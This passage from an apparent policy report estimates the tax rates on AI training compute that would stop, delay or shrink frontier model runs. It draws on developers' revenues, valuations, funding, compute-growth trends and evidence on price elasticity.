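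Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 is $35 billion. At GPT-5's 30% margin, that leaves $10.5 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI probably paid Microsoft for R&D compute in 2025. The break-even tax rate is therefore about zero, before counting any other costs. At a 40% margin, it would be about 32%.

Both results differ from what the companies expected when they made their decisions. Few people in 2025 would have expected Anthropic's sales to grow more than sevenfold, so its hindsight rate is probably too high. OpenAI's is probably too low, because it is spending in anticipation of revenue that it forecasts will triple to $105 billion in 2027. That forecast is somewhat suspect, since OpenAI gave it to investors while raising money from them.

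#### Valuations

Share prices at least reflect expectations of future profits. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a note from the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated the profits this valuation implied. Assuming that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year, Rolfes found that the valuation requires free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of $120–135 billion in 2030.

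The arithmetic is easy to approximate. At a 12% discount rate, cash flow of $130 billion a year, growing at 3%, is worth 130 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about $1.4 trillion, at the start of 2030. Discounting that at the same rate back to mid-2026 gives about $970 billion. Rolfes thinks Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to produce that much cash, up from about $50 billion.

Estimating the value of a single generation of models from this valuation takes two more assumptions. Suppose half of the $965 billion comes from models Anthropic hasn't begun to develop, spread evenly over ten generations. Each generation is then worth about $48 billion in today's money. This is already net of what investors expect Anthropic to spend on compute, so the break-even rate is this value divided by the compute cost, without subtracting one. If a generation takes $20 billion of R&D compute, the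 broad rate is about 240%. If only a fifth of the valuation comes from future models, the rate is 97%.

Investors don't reveal that share, because a valuation includes the products a company already sells, which would keep earning for a while if it never trained another model. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, which Rolfes lists with a valuation of $32 billion and no revenue, so its investors are paying entirely for models that don't exist yet.

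Valuations also change too quickly to support a precise tax rate. Rolfes's scenarios for Anthropic run from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, depending mostly on margins and growth. If half the value is in ten future generations, as before, the corresponding break-even rates run from 45% to 413%. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the company was worth $1.5 trillion by November. Three weeks earlier, Tully had written of an expected $1.8–2 trillion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip and AI industries, considers $6 trillion a realistic possibility.

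Competition may erode the profits behind all these figures. Sacra reports that Anthropic's price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A legal software company also moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. But lower profits across the industry don't always mean a lower V, because a developer that skips a generation might lose customers even faster.

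#### Compute commitments

A company that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to compute presumably expects to earn more than that from it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion by November 2026. According to Sacra, about half of that is due before 2031. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes an investor presentation in which OpenAI projects spending $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

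Such figures show that the companies expect V to exceed C, and so expect a break-even rate above zero, but they don't show how far above. A developer would sign the same contract whether it expected to earn 10% more than the cost or ten times the cost. Much of the capacity is also for inference rather than training. The expectations may turn out to be wrong, since Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. OpenAI's plans are even weaker evidence, because critics doubt the reliability of its non-binding commitments, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026).

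Taken together, the evidence is consistent with a broad break-even rate anywhere from about zero to several hundred per cent. That range includes the middle case of 200%, but also 50% and 400%.

### Whether the developer can pay the bill

A run can be worth doing and still be impossible to finance. The profits arrive over several years, and the tax may be due before the model has earned anything. If F is the most a developer can spend on a programme's compute and tax together, it has to stop at a rate of:

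t = F ÷ C − 1

Suppose the illustrative developer can raise only $15 billion for its $10 billion programme. It can then afford a tax of at most 50%, although the programme would be profitable up to a rate of 200%.

To give some idea of how tight this limit is, the table compares recent funding rounds with a $20 billion tax bill, which is what the illustrative developer would owe at break-even on the broad base. Amounts are before fees.

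| Developer | Funding in 2026 | Number of $20 billion bills it would cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $117.6 billion, November | 5.9 | Anthropic |
| SpaceX | $85.7 billion, June | 4.3 | Inquisitr |
| OpenAI | $122 billion, earlier in the year | 6.1 | Kitson |
| OpenAI | $20 billion sought, still open in December | 1 | Dina |

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies (Anthropic, 2026). The SpaceX figure, from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), covers the whole company, including its rocket business.

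Anthropic could clearly pay. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales raised that to about $264 billion. On the earlier assumptions about inference, its R&D compute probably costs $7–12 billion a year, so a 200% broad tax would take $14–24 billion a year. The company has other uses for the money, including $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, after paying for compute, in the first nine months of 2026.

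OpenAI is in a much weaker position. At the pace of early 2026, its R&D compute costs about $19 billion a year, so a 100% broad tax would use up almost all the money from the funding round it is trying to close. It already expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. A 200% tax would nearly double the 2027 figure, even if R&D compute stopped growing. OpenAI first sought $30 billion in this round, but had to lower both the amount and its valuation. Deutscher (2026) described progress in early November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, but the round was still open a month later. Dina adds that OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

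In principle, investors should finance any run that is profitable after tax. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion dilutes OpenAI's existing owners by only about 1.6%. But investors have to believe in the profits, and they may be less optimistic than the company's managers. Funding can also become scarce quickly. Within a year, OpenAI went from raising $122 billion to struggling to raise $20 billion. A tax might therefore stop several developers from training in a slump, even if all of them could have afforded it in a boom.

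Some suppliers would probably rather lend a developer the money for a tax than lose its order. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft all bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and all make money when it buys more computing. The government could also loosen the limit on what a developer can pay by collecting the tax in instalments after the model goes on sale, or tighten it by collecting the full amount before the run begins.

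### Which developers stop first

A frontier model costs roughly the same to develop whether it is the best on the market or the third best, but the best one earns far more. Suppose three hypothetical developers each have a $10 billion R&D programme. If the programmes are worth $60 billion, $30 billion and $14 billion, the broad break-even rates are 500%, 200% and 40%. A 100% tax would stop the weakest developer and cost each of the others $10 billion.

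Some of its customers would then move to the remaining developers. If that adds $5 billion to the value of the second developer's programme, its break-even rate rises from 200% to 250%. So a tax that removes weak competitors raises the rate needed to stop the others, and a gradual increase might have to end at a higher rate than first estimated.

Developers' reported spending on R&D compute varies widely relative to their revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 cost slightly less than its revenue. MiniMax's cost 2.7 times its revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai's cost almost seven times its revenue of $27 million in the first half. Young companies often spend ahead of their sales, so these figures don't prove that MiniMax's and Z.ai's programmes were worth less than they cost. But the two companies would have had to raise nearly all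 of the tax from investors.

A narrow tax would probably be harder on MiniMax too. Final runs took 22.6% of its R&D compute, so a 100% narrow tax would have added about $32 million, or 10%, to its total costs, compared with 4% for the illustrative developer. This comparison assumes no exemption for small runs, though a law aimed at frontier developers would probably have one.

A commercially weak developer can keep training under the tax if it has a rich owner. Rolfes puts the annualised revenue of SpaceX's AI business at $3.2 billion in June 2026, compared with $47 billion for Anthropic, but SpaceX could have paid a large tax bill out of its share sale. Google can likewise draw on its other businesses. The first developers to stop would therefore be those with low expected profits and no one to cover their losses, and these are more likely to be independent start-ups than the AI divisions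 of large companies.

### Founders who want more than profit

The break-even formula assumes that a developer cares only about money. Some founders also want to build very powerful AI before anyone else does, or believe that the world will be safer if they do. Suppose the people who control the illustrative developer would give up $10 billion of profit to see the programme go ahead. That is equivalent to adding $10 billion to V, which raises the broad break-even rate from 200% to 300%.

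Other aims can lower the rate. If the founders worry about the dangers of a particular model and would pay $10 billion to avoid training it, the broad rate falls to 100%. A tax might then give them a reason for not training the model that they could defend to their investors.

Anthropic has unusual freedom to act on such aims. According to its prospectus, it is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders who thought a heavily taxed run was a waste of money could not easily stop it.

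The effect of the founders' aims is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But he also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI. Founders who believe this would probably pay a tax well above the rate at which an ordinary company would stop.

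Founders determined to train at any price would still be limited by the money they could raise. If the illustrative developer's founders could raise only $15 billion, a broad tax of a little over 50% would stop them. With $100 billion, they could pay a tax of up to 900%.

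## Finding the rate that delays or shrinks a run

Delaying a run takes a much higher tax rate than shrinking it. A narrow tax has to reach about 1,400% before the illustrative developer gains by waiting a year, but a 10% tax is enough to make the final run somewhat smaller.

### When waiting pays

A developer that puts off a run for a year earns a return on the money in the meantime and then buys the same compute for less. Call the yearly return r and the yearly fall in the price of compute g. Under a percentage tax, the tax falls along with the price, so the developer saves on the whole taxed cost, C × (1 + t). But it also loses some profit by having the model a year later. Call that loss L. Waiting pays if:

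(r + g) × C × (1 + t) > L

The delay rate is the t that makes the two sides equal:

t = L ÷ ((r + g) × C) − 1

Suppose r and g add up to 40% and a year's delay would cost the illustrative developer $6 billion in profit. Without a tax, waiting a year saves only $400 million on the $1 billion run. The run's taxed cost has to reach $15 billion before 40% of it covers the $6 billion loss, so the delay rate is a 1,400% tax.

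The 40% is close to what recent chip prices imply. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the price of computation has fallen about 33% a year. Adding a 10% return on the money brings the total to 43%. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth in performance is 36% to 66% a year, which puts the delay rate between about 1,100% and 1,540%.

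Prices have not fallen steadily, though. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on purchase prices, but most developers rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026. A developer that expects the price of compute to stay flat saves only the 10% return by waiting, so its delay rate is 5,900%. If it expects prices to rise by more than 10% a year, no percentage tax will make it wait, because next year's tax bill would rise with the price.

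The loss from being late matters even more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial". His reason was that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer that released its model a year late might therefore be behind all its American rivals and level with the Chinese.

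If a year's delay cost the illustrative developer $15 billion of the run's $20 billion value, the delay rate would be 3,650%. This is above the break-even rate of 1,900%, so as the tax rose, the company would cancel the run rather than delay it. With savings of 40% a year, the company would delay before cancelling only if a year's delay cost less than 40% of the run's value, or $8 billion in this case.

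When waiting costs this little, stopping the run for good also takes a higher tax rate. At a 2,000% tax, training now would cost $21 billion and lose $1 billion. With L at $6 billion, the same run next year would be worth $14 billion and cost $12.6 billion in today's money, so the developer waits. It gives up on the run only at about 2,230%.

#### Other bases and other expectations

A per-FLOP tax gives a developer much less reason to wait, because the tax on a given run stays the same as compute gets cheaper. Delaying the tax payment saves only the 10% return on that money. With r at 10%, g at 30% and a $6 billion loss, the tax bill would have to reach $56 billion to make waiting worthwhile, but $19 billion would be enough to stop the run.

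On the broad base, the developer would have to delay its whole $10 billion programme. If a year's delay costs 30% of the programme's $30 billion value, as it does for the final run, L is $9 billion and the delay rate is 125%. But the developer would probably keep paying its researchers while it waited. If that costs another $3 billion, the delay rate rises to 200%, the same as the broad break-even rate.

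The prospect of repeal can lower the delay rate. If the illustrative developer is certain that a new government will repeal the narrow tax in a year, waiting saves the whole tax bill, and the delay rate falls from 1,400% to 560%. If it sees a 50% chance of repeal, the rate is 800%.

### How a tax makes the run smaller

To see how much a tax shrinks a run, suppose the run's value grows with the logarithm of its compute, so that each doubling adds the same number of dollars. Let x be the amount of compute, p its price before tax, and a a constant that measures how valuable compute is. Apart from terms that don't depend on x, the developer's profit is:

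a × ln(x) − p × x × (1 + t)

A little more compute adds a ÷ x to the value and p × (1 + t) to the cost. The best size is where the two are equal, which gives:

p × x × (1 + t) = a

The left side is the developer's total spending on the run, including the tax. This total is the same at any tax rate t, so the compute it buys falls to 1 ÷ (1 + t) of what it would be without the tax.

For the illustrative developer, a is $1 billion. At a 10% tax, the developer buys $909 million of compute and pays $91 million in tax, so the run is 9% smaller. At 100%, it buys half the planned compute, and at 400% it buys a fifth. Halving the run lowers its value by $693 million, a small part of $20 billion, but saves $1 billion compared with paying the 100% tax on the full run.

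The logarithm is an assumption about profits that implies a price elasticity of 1. With a constant elasticity ε, a tax at rate t multiplies compute by 1 ÷ (1 + t)^ε. A 100% tax then cuts compute by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 75% if it is 2. Developers' responses to past price changes give some evidence of the actual elasticity.

A smaller run produces a somewhat weaker model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much weaker, using the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR. This is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by about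 0.45%. At that rate, halving the compute shortens the time horizon by 27%, and the 9% cut in compute caused by a 10% tax shortens it by about 4%. Two families of fairly old models are limited evidence, but these losses seem small compared with the cuts in compute.

### Turning a smaller run into a delay

Training compute grows so fast that a developer soon makes up a cut in size. If its runs would have grown by a factor of G each year, the taxed runs are smaller by (1 + t)^ε but grow at the same pace. The delay is the time they need to grow back by that factor:

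delay in years = ε × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(G)

With an elasticity of 1 and fivefold growth, a 10% tax delays runs of any given size by about three weeks. A 100% tax delays them by about five months and a 400% tax by one year.

#### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The current growth rate is hard to estimate because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, and GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

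Broader measures show somewhat slower growth. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts growth of 4.1x a year for all AI computing, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x, with the lower one given three times the weight.

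The leading developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the top five probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of that stock within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than chip production allows.

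Runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year according to Epoch AI, which calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers are likely to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training-compute growth of 5x a year would drop to about 3.6x. Larger clusters also take longer to plan and build, so Epoch AI expected in 2025 that growth would soon slow.

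Slower growth makes a given tax more effective, because a developer then needs longer to grow back to the size it had planned.

#### Adding better algorithms

A narrow tax makes final runs smaller, but algorithms keep improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by about 3.5 each year, though their confidence interval is very wide. G has to include this progress to give the delay in reaching a particular capability. Compute growth of 5x a year then becomes combined growth of 17.5x, and a 100% tax causes a delay of 2.9 months instead of 5.2.

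All the delays in this table assume an elasticity of 1. They would be half as long with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Yearly growth without the tax | 10% tax | 100% tax | 400% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x, training compute since 2020 | 3.1 weeks | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 4x, OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 3.6 weeks | 6 months | 14 months |
| 2.5x, new AI chips | 5.4 weeks | 9.1 months | 21 months |
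| 17.5x, 5x with better algorithms | 1.7 weeks | 2.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 14x, 4x with better algorithms | 1.9 weeks | 3.2 months | 7.3 months |

### Whether the tax also slows algorithms

A broad tax also makes experiments more expensive, which might slow algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of research, the pace of that progress depends on how much compute goes into experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find. If experiments are half as large as they would have been, algorithms gradually fall behind until their delay matches that of compute. On the 5x trend, a 100% broad tax would then delay capabilities by 2.9 months at first and by close to 5.2 months later.

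The model assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress no longer depends on more compute. The assumption looks less safe now than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding-agent work used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. But those agents also run on compute, which a broad tax would cover.

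*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect from taxing experiments. Barnett listed 36 innovations in the first stage of training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, although some of these needed many chips for a short test. The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed developers kept secret, so they probably understate the compute that innovation needs. Among the innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount also grew by about 2.5x a year. Even so, researchers short of compute would choose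 experiments that need less of it, and a tax that halves their compute is far milder than the caps Barnett considered. The delay from a broad tax may therefore be closer to 2.9 months than to 5.2.

Anthropic's recent pause suggests that postponing a final run does little to delay dangerous capabilities while other research continues. The company put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the median delay in dangerous capabilities is only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, but considers this a slight underestimate. With fivefold growth and an elasticity of 1, a narrow tax of about 20% would delay final runs by the same six weeks. Because a tax would affect every later run at every developer, it would probably delay dangerous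 capabilities more than one company's single pause, but perhaps by less than six weeks.

Deep cuts to R&D compute might have a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration caused by AI improving AI) by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the limit cuts this compute to less than a quarter of its starting level. A broad tax of about 330% would cut it by the same proportion if the elasticity were 1, and the delay formula gives a delay of 11 months for that tax at fivefold growth. The two estimates measure different things, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

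### Why a constant rate doesn't slow growth

A constant 100% tax halves every year's run, so the runs still grow fivefold a year and the developer stays about five months behind.

The tax rate has to keep rising to slow the growth of training compute. Suppose a government wants compute to grow by 2.24x a year instead of 5x, so that two years of growth equal one year of untaxed growth. With an elasticity of 1, the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price must grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 2.24, or about 2.24, each year. This table counts the size of today's untaxed run as 1.

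| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a tax | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Run with a constant 100% tax | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Run growing by 2.24x a year | 1 | 2.24 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Tax rate needed for 2.24x growth | 0% | 124% | 400% | 1,020% |

After three years, the developer is 18 months behind, and it falls another six months behind each year. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the rate has to reach about 12,400% by the third year.

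The tax bill also becomes very large. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. At that pace, the illustrative developer's spending on a run would grow from $1 billion to $43 billion in three years. Under the 1,020% tax, the developer would spend about $4 billion of that on compute and $39 billion on tax.

Slower compute growth could nevertheless cause a much longer delay than a one-off shift. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14. When they add research staff to the model, the growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If OpenAI's compute followed the company's own 2025 projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that the first model able to do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in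 2033 instead of 2029. These dates assume no large speed-up from AI doing its own research.

The timing of the extra time also matters for safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds that limiting AI research to a constant percentage of a company's compute gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A tax that holds R&D compute at a fixed fraction of its untaxed level would probably have the same weakness. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine a limit on research compute, which works immediately, with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, which does more in the long run.

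#### Taxes that tighten without a change in the law

A fixed per-FLOP tax slows growth a little, because it becomes a larger percentage of the price as compute gets cheaper. If it starts at 100% and performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, it reaches about 330% after three years. With fivefold annual growth in compute and an elasticity of 1, the delay lengthens from 5 months to 11. At most, such a tax can cancel the gains from cheaper chips, so compute would still grow as fast as developers' budgets, at about 3.4x a year.

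*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* recommends taxing larger training runs at higher rates. Such a tax can shrink a run as much as a flat tax does while collecting less money. Suppose the rate is 100% on a run as large as the illustrative developer's and changes in proportion to size, so that a run twice as large pays 200%. The developer would halve its run, as it would under a flat 100% tax, but would pay $250 million in tax instead of $500 million. The lower tax bill has the same effect because adding compute also raises the rate on the rest of the run.

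Such a schedule also slows growth, since larger runs face higher rates. If untaxed runs would have grown 5x a year, taxed runs grow 2.7x in the first year, 2.4x in the second and 2.3x in the third. By then the average rate is about 770%, so the government still collects very large sums, but the legislature hasn't had to vote for each increase.

### Training before the tax starts

If the illustrative developer can finish its run before a 100% narrow tax begins, it avoids a loss of $693 million. This loss is smaller than the $1 billion tax bill on the full run because the developer could respond to the tax by halving the run. It would therefore spend up to $693 million to finish in time, for example by renting chips at short notice or skipping some experiments. For a 10% tax, it would spend up to $95 million.

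With a year's notice, a developer could finish a nine-month run before the tax starts, if it has enough chips. It couldn't build many new data centres in that time, since Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years. It would have to move chips from inference to training, which would disappoint some customers, or pay other companies for theirs. Under a broad tax, it could also generate artificial training data early and store it. The AI Futures Project expects companies to try this if the law bans them from using compute for training.

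The government could tax all computation after the starting date, including the rest of any unfinished run. A developer could then no longer escape the tax by starting a run the day before, but would still have reason to do as much of the work as possible beforehand. Either way, some models would arrive earlier than planned. Training compute would then drop sharply once the tax began, so comparing the months before and after would exaggerate the tax's effect.

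A tax rate that rises every year gives developers a lasting reason to train sooner. In the 2.24x example, compute gets about a third cheaper each year, but the tax rises so fast that the total price of a given run still goes up by about 50% a year. The schedule that slows growth in compute therefore also removes the savings from waiting for cheaper chips, which might have led developers to delay a run.

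### Catching up after the tax ends

A temporary tax can lead to faster progress later. felipecalerof argues that chips and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown, even though developers can't make full use of them. This unused potential is called an overhang. When the restriction ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models with much better methods, and progress "snaps back" towards its old path.

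Suppose a government repeals a 400% tax after several years. If the elasticity is 1, the tax has kept final runs at a fifth of the size they would otherwise have been. If developers return to their old path within a year, their runs grow 25-fold in that year instead of fivefold. Models arrive no earlier than they would have without the tax, but society has less time to adjust to each new generation.

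In felipecalerof's view, a slowdown matters most in a critical window, when models are capable enough for safety work to be especially useful but not yet very dangerous. A six-month pause well before that window adds no time inside it, and may shorten that time if progress is still catching up. A slowdown has to last through the window to help. A growing overhang also makes the restriction harder to enforce, because more companies can afford to reach the forbidden level and each would gain more by doing so. A tax relieves some of this pressure because developers can pay for more compute as its value rises, though felipecalerof notes that the tax then slows them less.

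Full catch-up is far from certain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says the restriction must end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and progress must be able to return most of the way to its old path. The second condition is easier to meet after a narrow tax. A final run uses perhaps a tenth of R&D compute, so a developer could enlarge it fivefold by taking chips from experiments and inference. After a broad tax, the developer would need about five times as much R&D compute in total. Much of that might not exist, because years of weaker demand could have slowed chip production and the improvements that come with it. felipecalerof thinks this effect would shrink the overhang from a long slowdown.

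The government can also control how suddenly the tax ends. If it phased out the 400% tax over four years, reducing the ratio of the taxed price of compute to the untaxed price by the same proportion each year, training runs would grow about 7.5x a year.

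## What developers' responses to past price changes show

The delays in the last section mostly assume a price elasticity of 1. No government has taxed training compute yet, so evidence on the true figure must come from other things that change what buyers pay, such as chip makers' profits, shortages, tariffs and tax breaks. Most of this evidence is consistent with an elasticity of about 0.5 to 1.5 over several years, and a lower one in the first year.

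### What buyers already pay above cost

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means its prices were about four times what its products cost to make. For buyers, this is much like a 300% tax on production costs, paid to Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue still grew 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion.

Chips are only part of the cost of compute. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a think-tank brief, estimates that about 54 cents of each dollar spent on data centres goes on semiconductors. If all those chips carried Nvidia's margin, about 40 cents of each dollar would be chip makers' gross profit. That profit works like a 68% tax on the remaining 60 cents. Since Nvidia doesn't make all the chips, the true rate may well be lower.

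Buyers have paid a large markup, but that doesn't show how much more compute they would have bought without it. A textbook pricing rule gives a hint. A seller earns the most profit when its margin equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its product, so Nvidia's margin of 74.8% implies an elasticity of 1.34 for its products. The elasticity for all compute should be lower, because buyers put off by Nvidia's price can switch to chips from Google or AMD rather than buy less compute.

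The rule also assumes that Nvidia could sell more by charging less. It can't do that in a shortage, so the calculation isn't valid then. The calculation is weak evidence against elasticities far above 1.3, and it doesn't help rule out low ones.

### Rising prices and rising orders

Renting chips became more expensive in 2026. The cloud company Nebius announced that in October its hourly price would rise from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a newer B300, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. These are on-demand list prices, and many buyers pay less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53.

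Buyers kept ordering more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion for the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend more than $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and 60% more than that in 2027 (金融界, *TrendForce上调九大云巨头资本开支预测 今年总额将超9570亿美元*, 2026).

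Demand was growing quickly when prices rose, and this was probably a large part of why they rose, so the price increases don't show that these companies don't care about price. If buyers would have doubled their purchases at the old price, a 30% price increase could lead them to buy less than that even though their purchases still grew.

| Elasticity | Compute bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
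| 0.5 | up 75% | up 128% |
| 1 | up 54% | up 100% |
| 2 | up 18% | up 54% |

Spending rises by more than half in every row, even though buyers with an elasticity of 2 buy about 40% less compute than they would have at the old price. To tell the rows apart, an economist would have to know how much compute the companies would have bought at the old price.

#### Amazon and the price of memory

One case comes closer to separating price from demand. Chen (2026) reports in *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion* that in July 2026 Amazon raised its capital spending plan for the year by about $20 billion, to $220 billion, and attributed the increase to memory prices. If that explanation is literally true, Amazon was buying the same equipment for 10% more money, so its elasticity within the year was close to zero. With an elasticity of 1, it would have bought less equipment and kept its spending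 at $200 billion.

But this is one company's explanation of its own budget, and the company had presumably committed much of the year's spending by July. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but that wasn't a response to price either. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

Amazon could also pay out of its own cash, but that is becoming harder. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. 金融界 describes money as the latest bottleneck, after chips, memory and electricity. Higher prices encouraged suppliers to relieve the earlier shortages, but they make a shortage of money worse. If money is now the bottleneck, companies may respond more to the next price rise than they did to the last one.

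#### Fewer, more expensive servers

Import statistics are no better as evidence of insensitivity to price, although they appear to show a very low elasticity. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, finds that US imports of computer processing units from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to three and a half times its 2019 level. Treating the fall as a response to price gives an elasticity of about 0.08.

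But a server bought in 2025 does far more computation than one bought in 2019, so the price of computation itself may have fallen. Buyers also switched suppliers. According to CSIS, Mexico provided roughly 70% of US server imports between 2019 and 2022, but by 2025 Taiwan was supplying more than Mexico did.

### A tariff that data centres don't pay

In January 2026 the US government put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, lists seven exemptions, including one for chips for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that processing units worth US$143 billion entered the country in the first half of 2026, almost entirely free of the tariff. Orders didn't fall, but the price hadn't risen, so this doesn't show how developers respond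 to higher prices.

The government is reviewing the exemption. If the exemption ends, economists could compare orders before and after, preferably for companies that build both in the US and abroad.

For now there are only forecasts. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that computing equipment is 78% of data-centre spending and that the US imports 80% of it. A 25% tariff on the imported equipment would therefore raise the cost of a data centre by 15.6%. CCIA expects companies to cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad about 20% of their planned spending. The last column below shows the elasticities implied by its forecasts, calculated with the same constant-elasticity formula as before.

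| Type of builder | Share of planned spending | Affected by a 15.6% cost increase | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 60% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Data-centre developers and AI-focused operators | 30% | 40% | 3.5 |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 1.5 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 1.5 |

The percentages affected are CCIA's judgements, and its members want to keep the exemption. The percentages also include data centres that move abroad, which reduces American investment but not necessarily the world's compute. So 1.5 is probably too high for a tax that companies can't avoid by moving.

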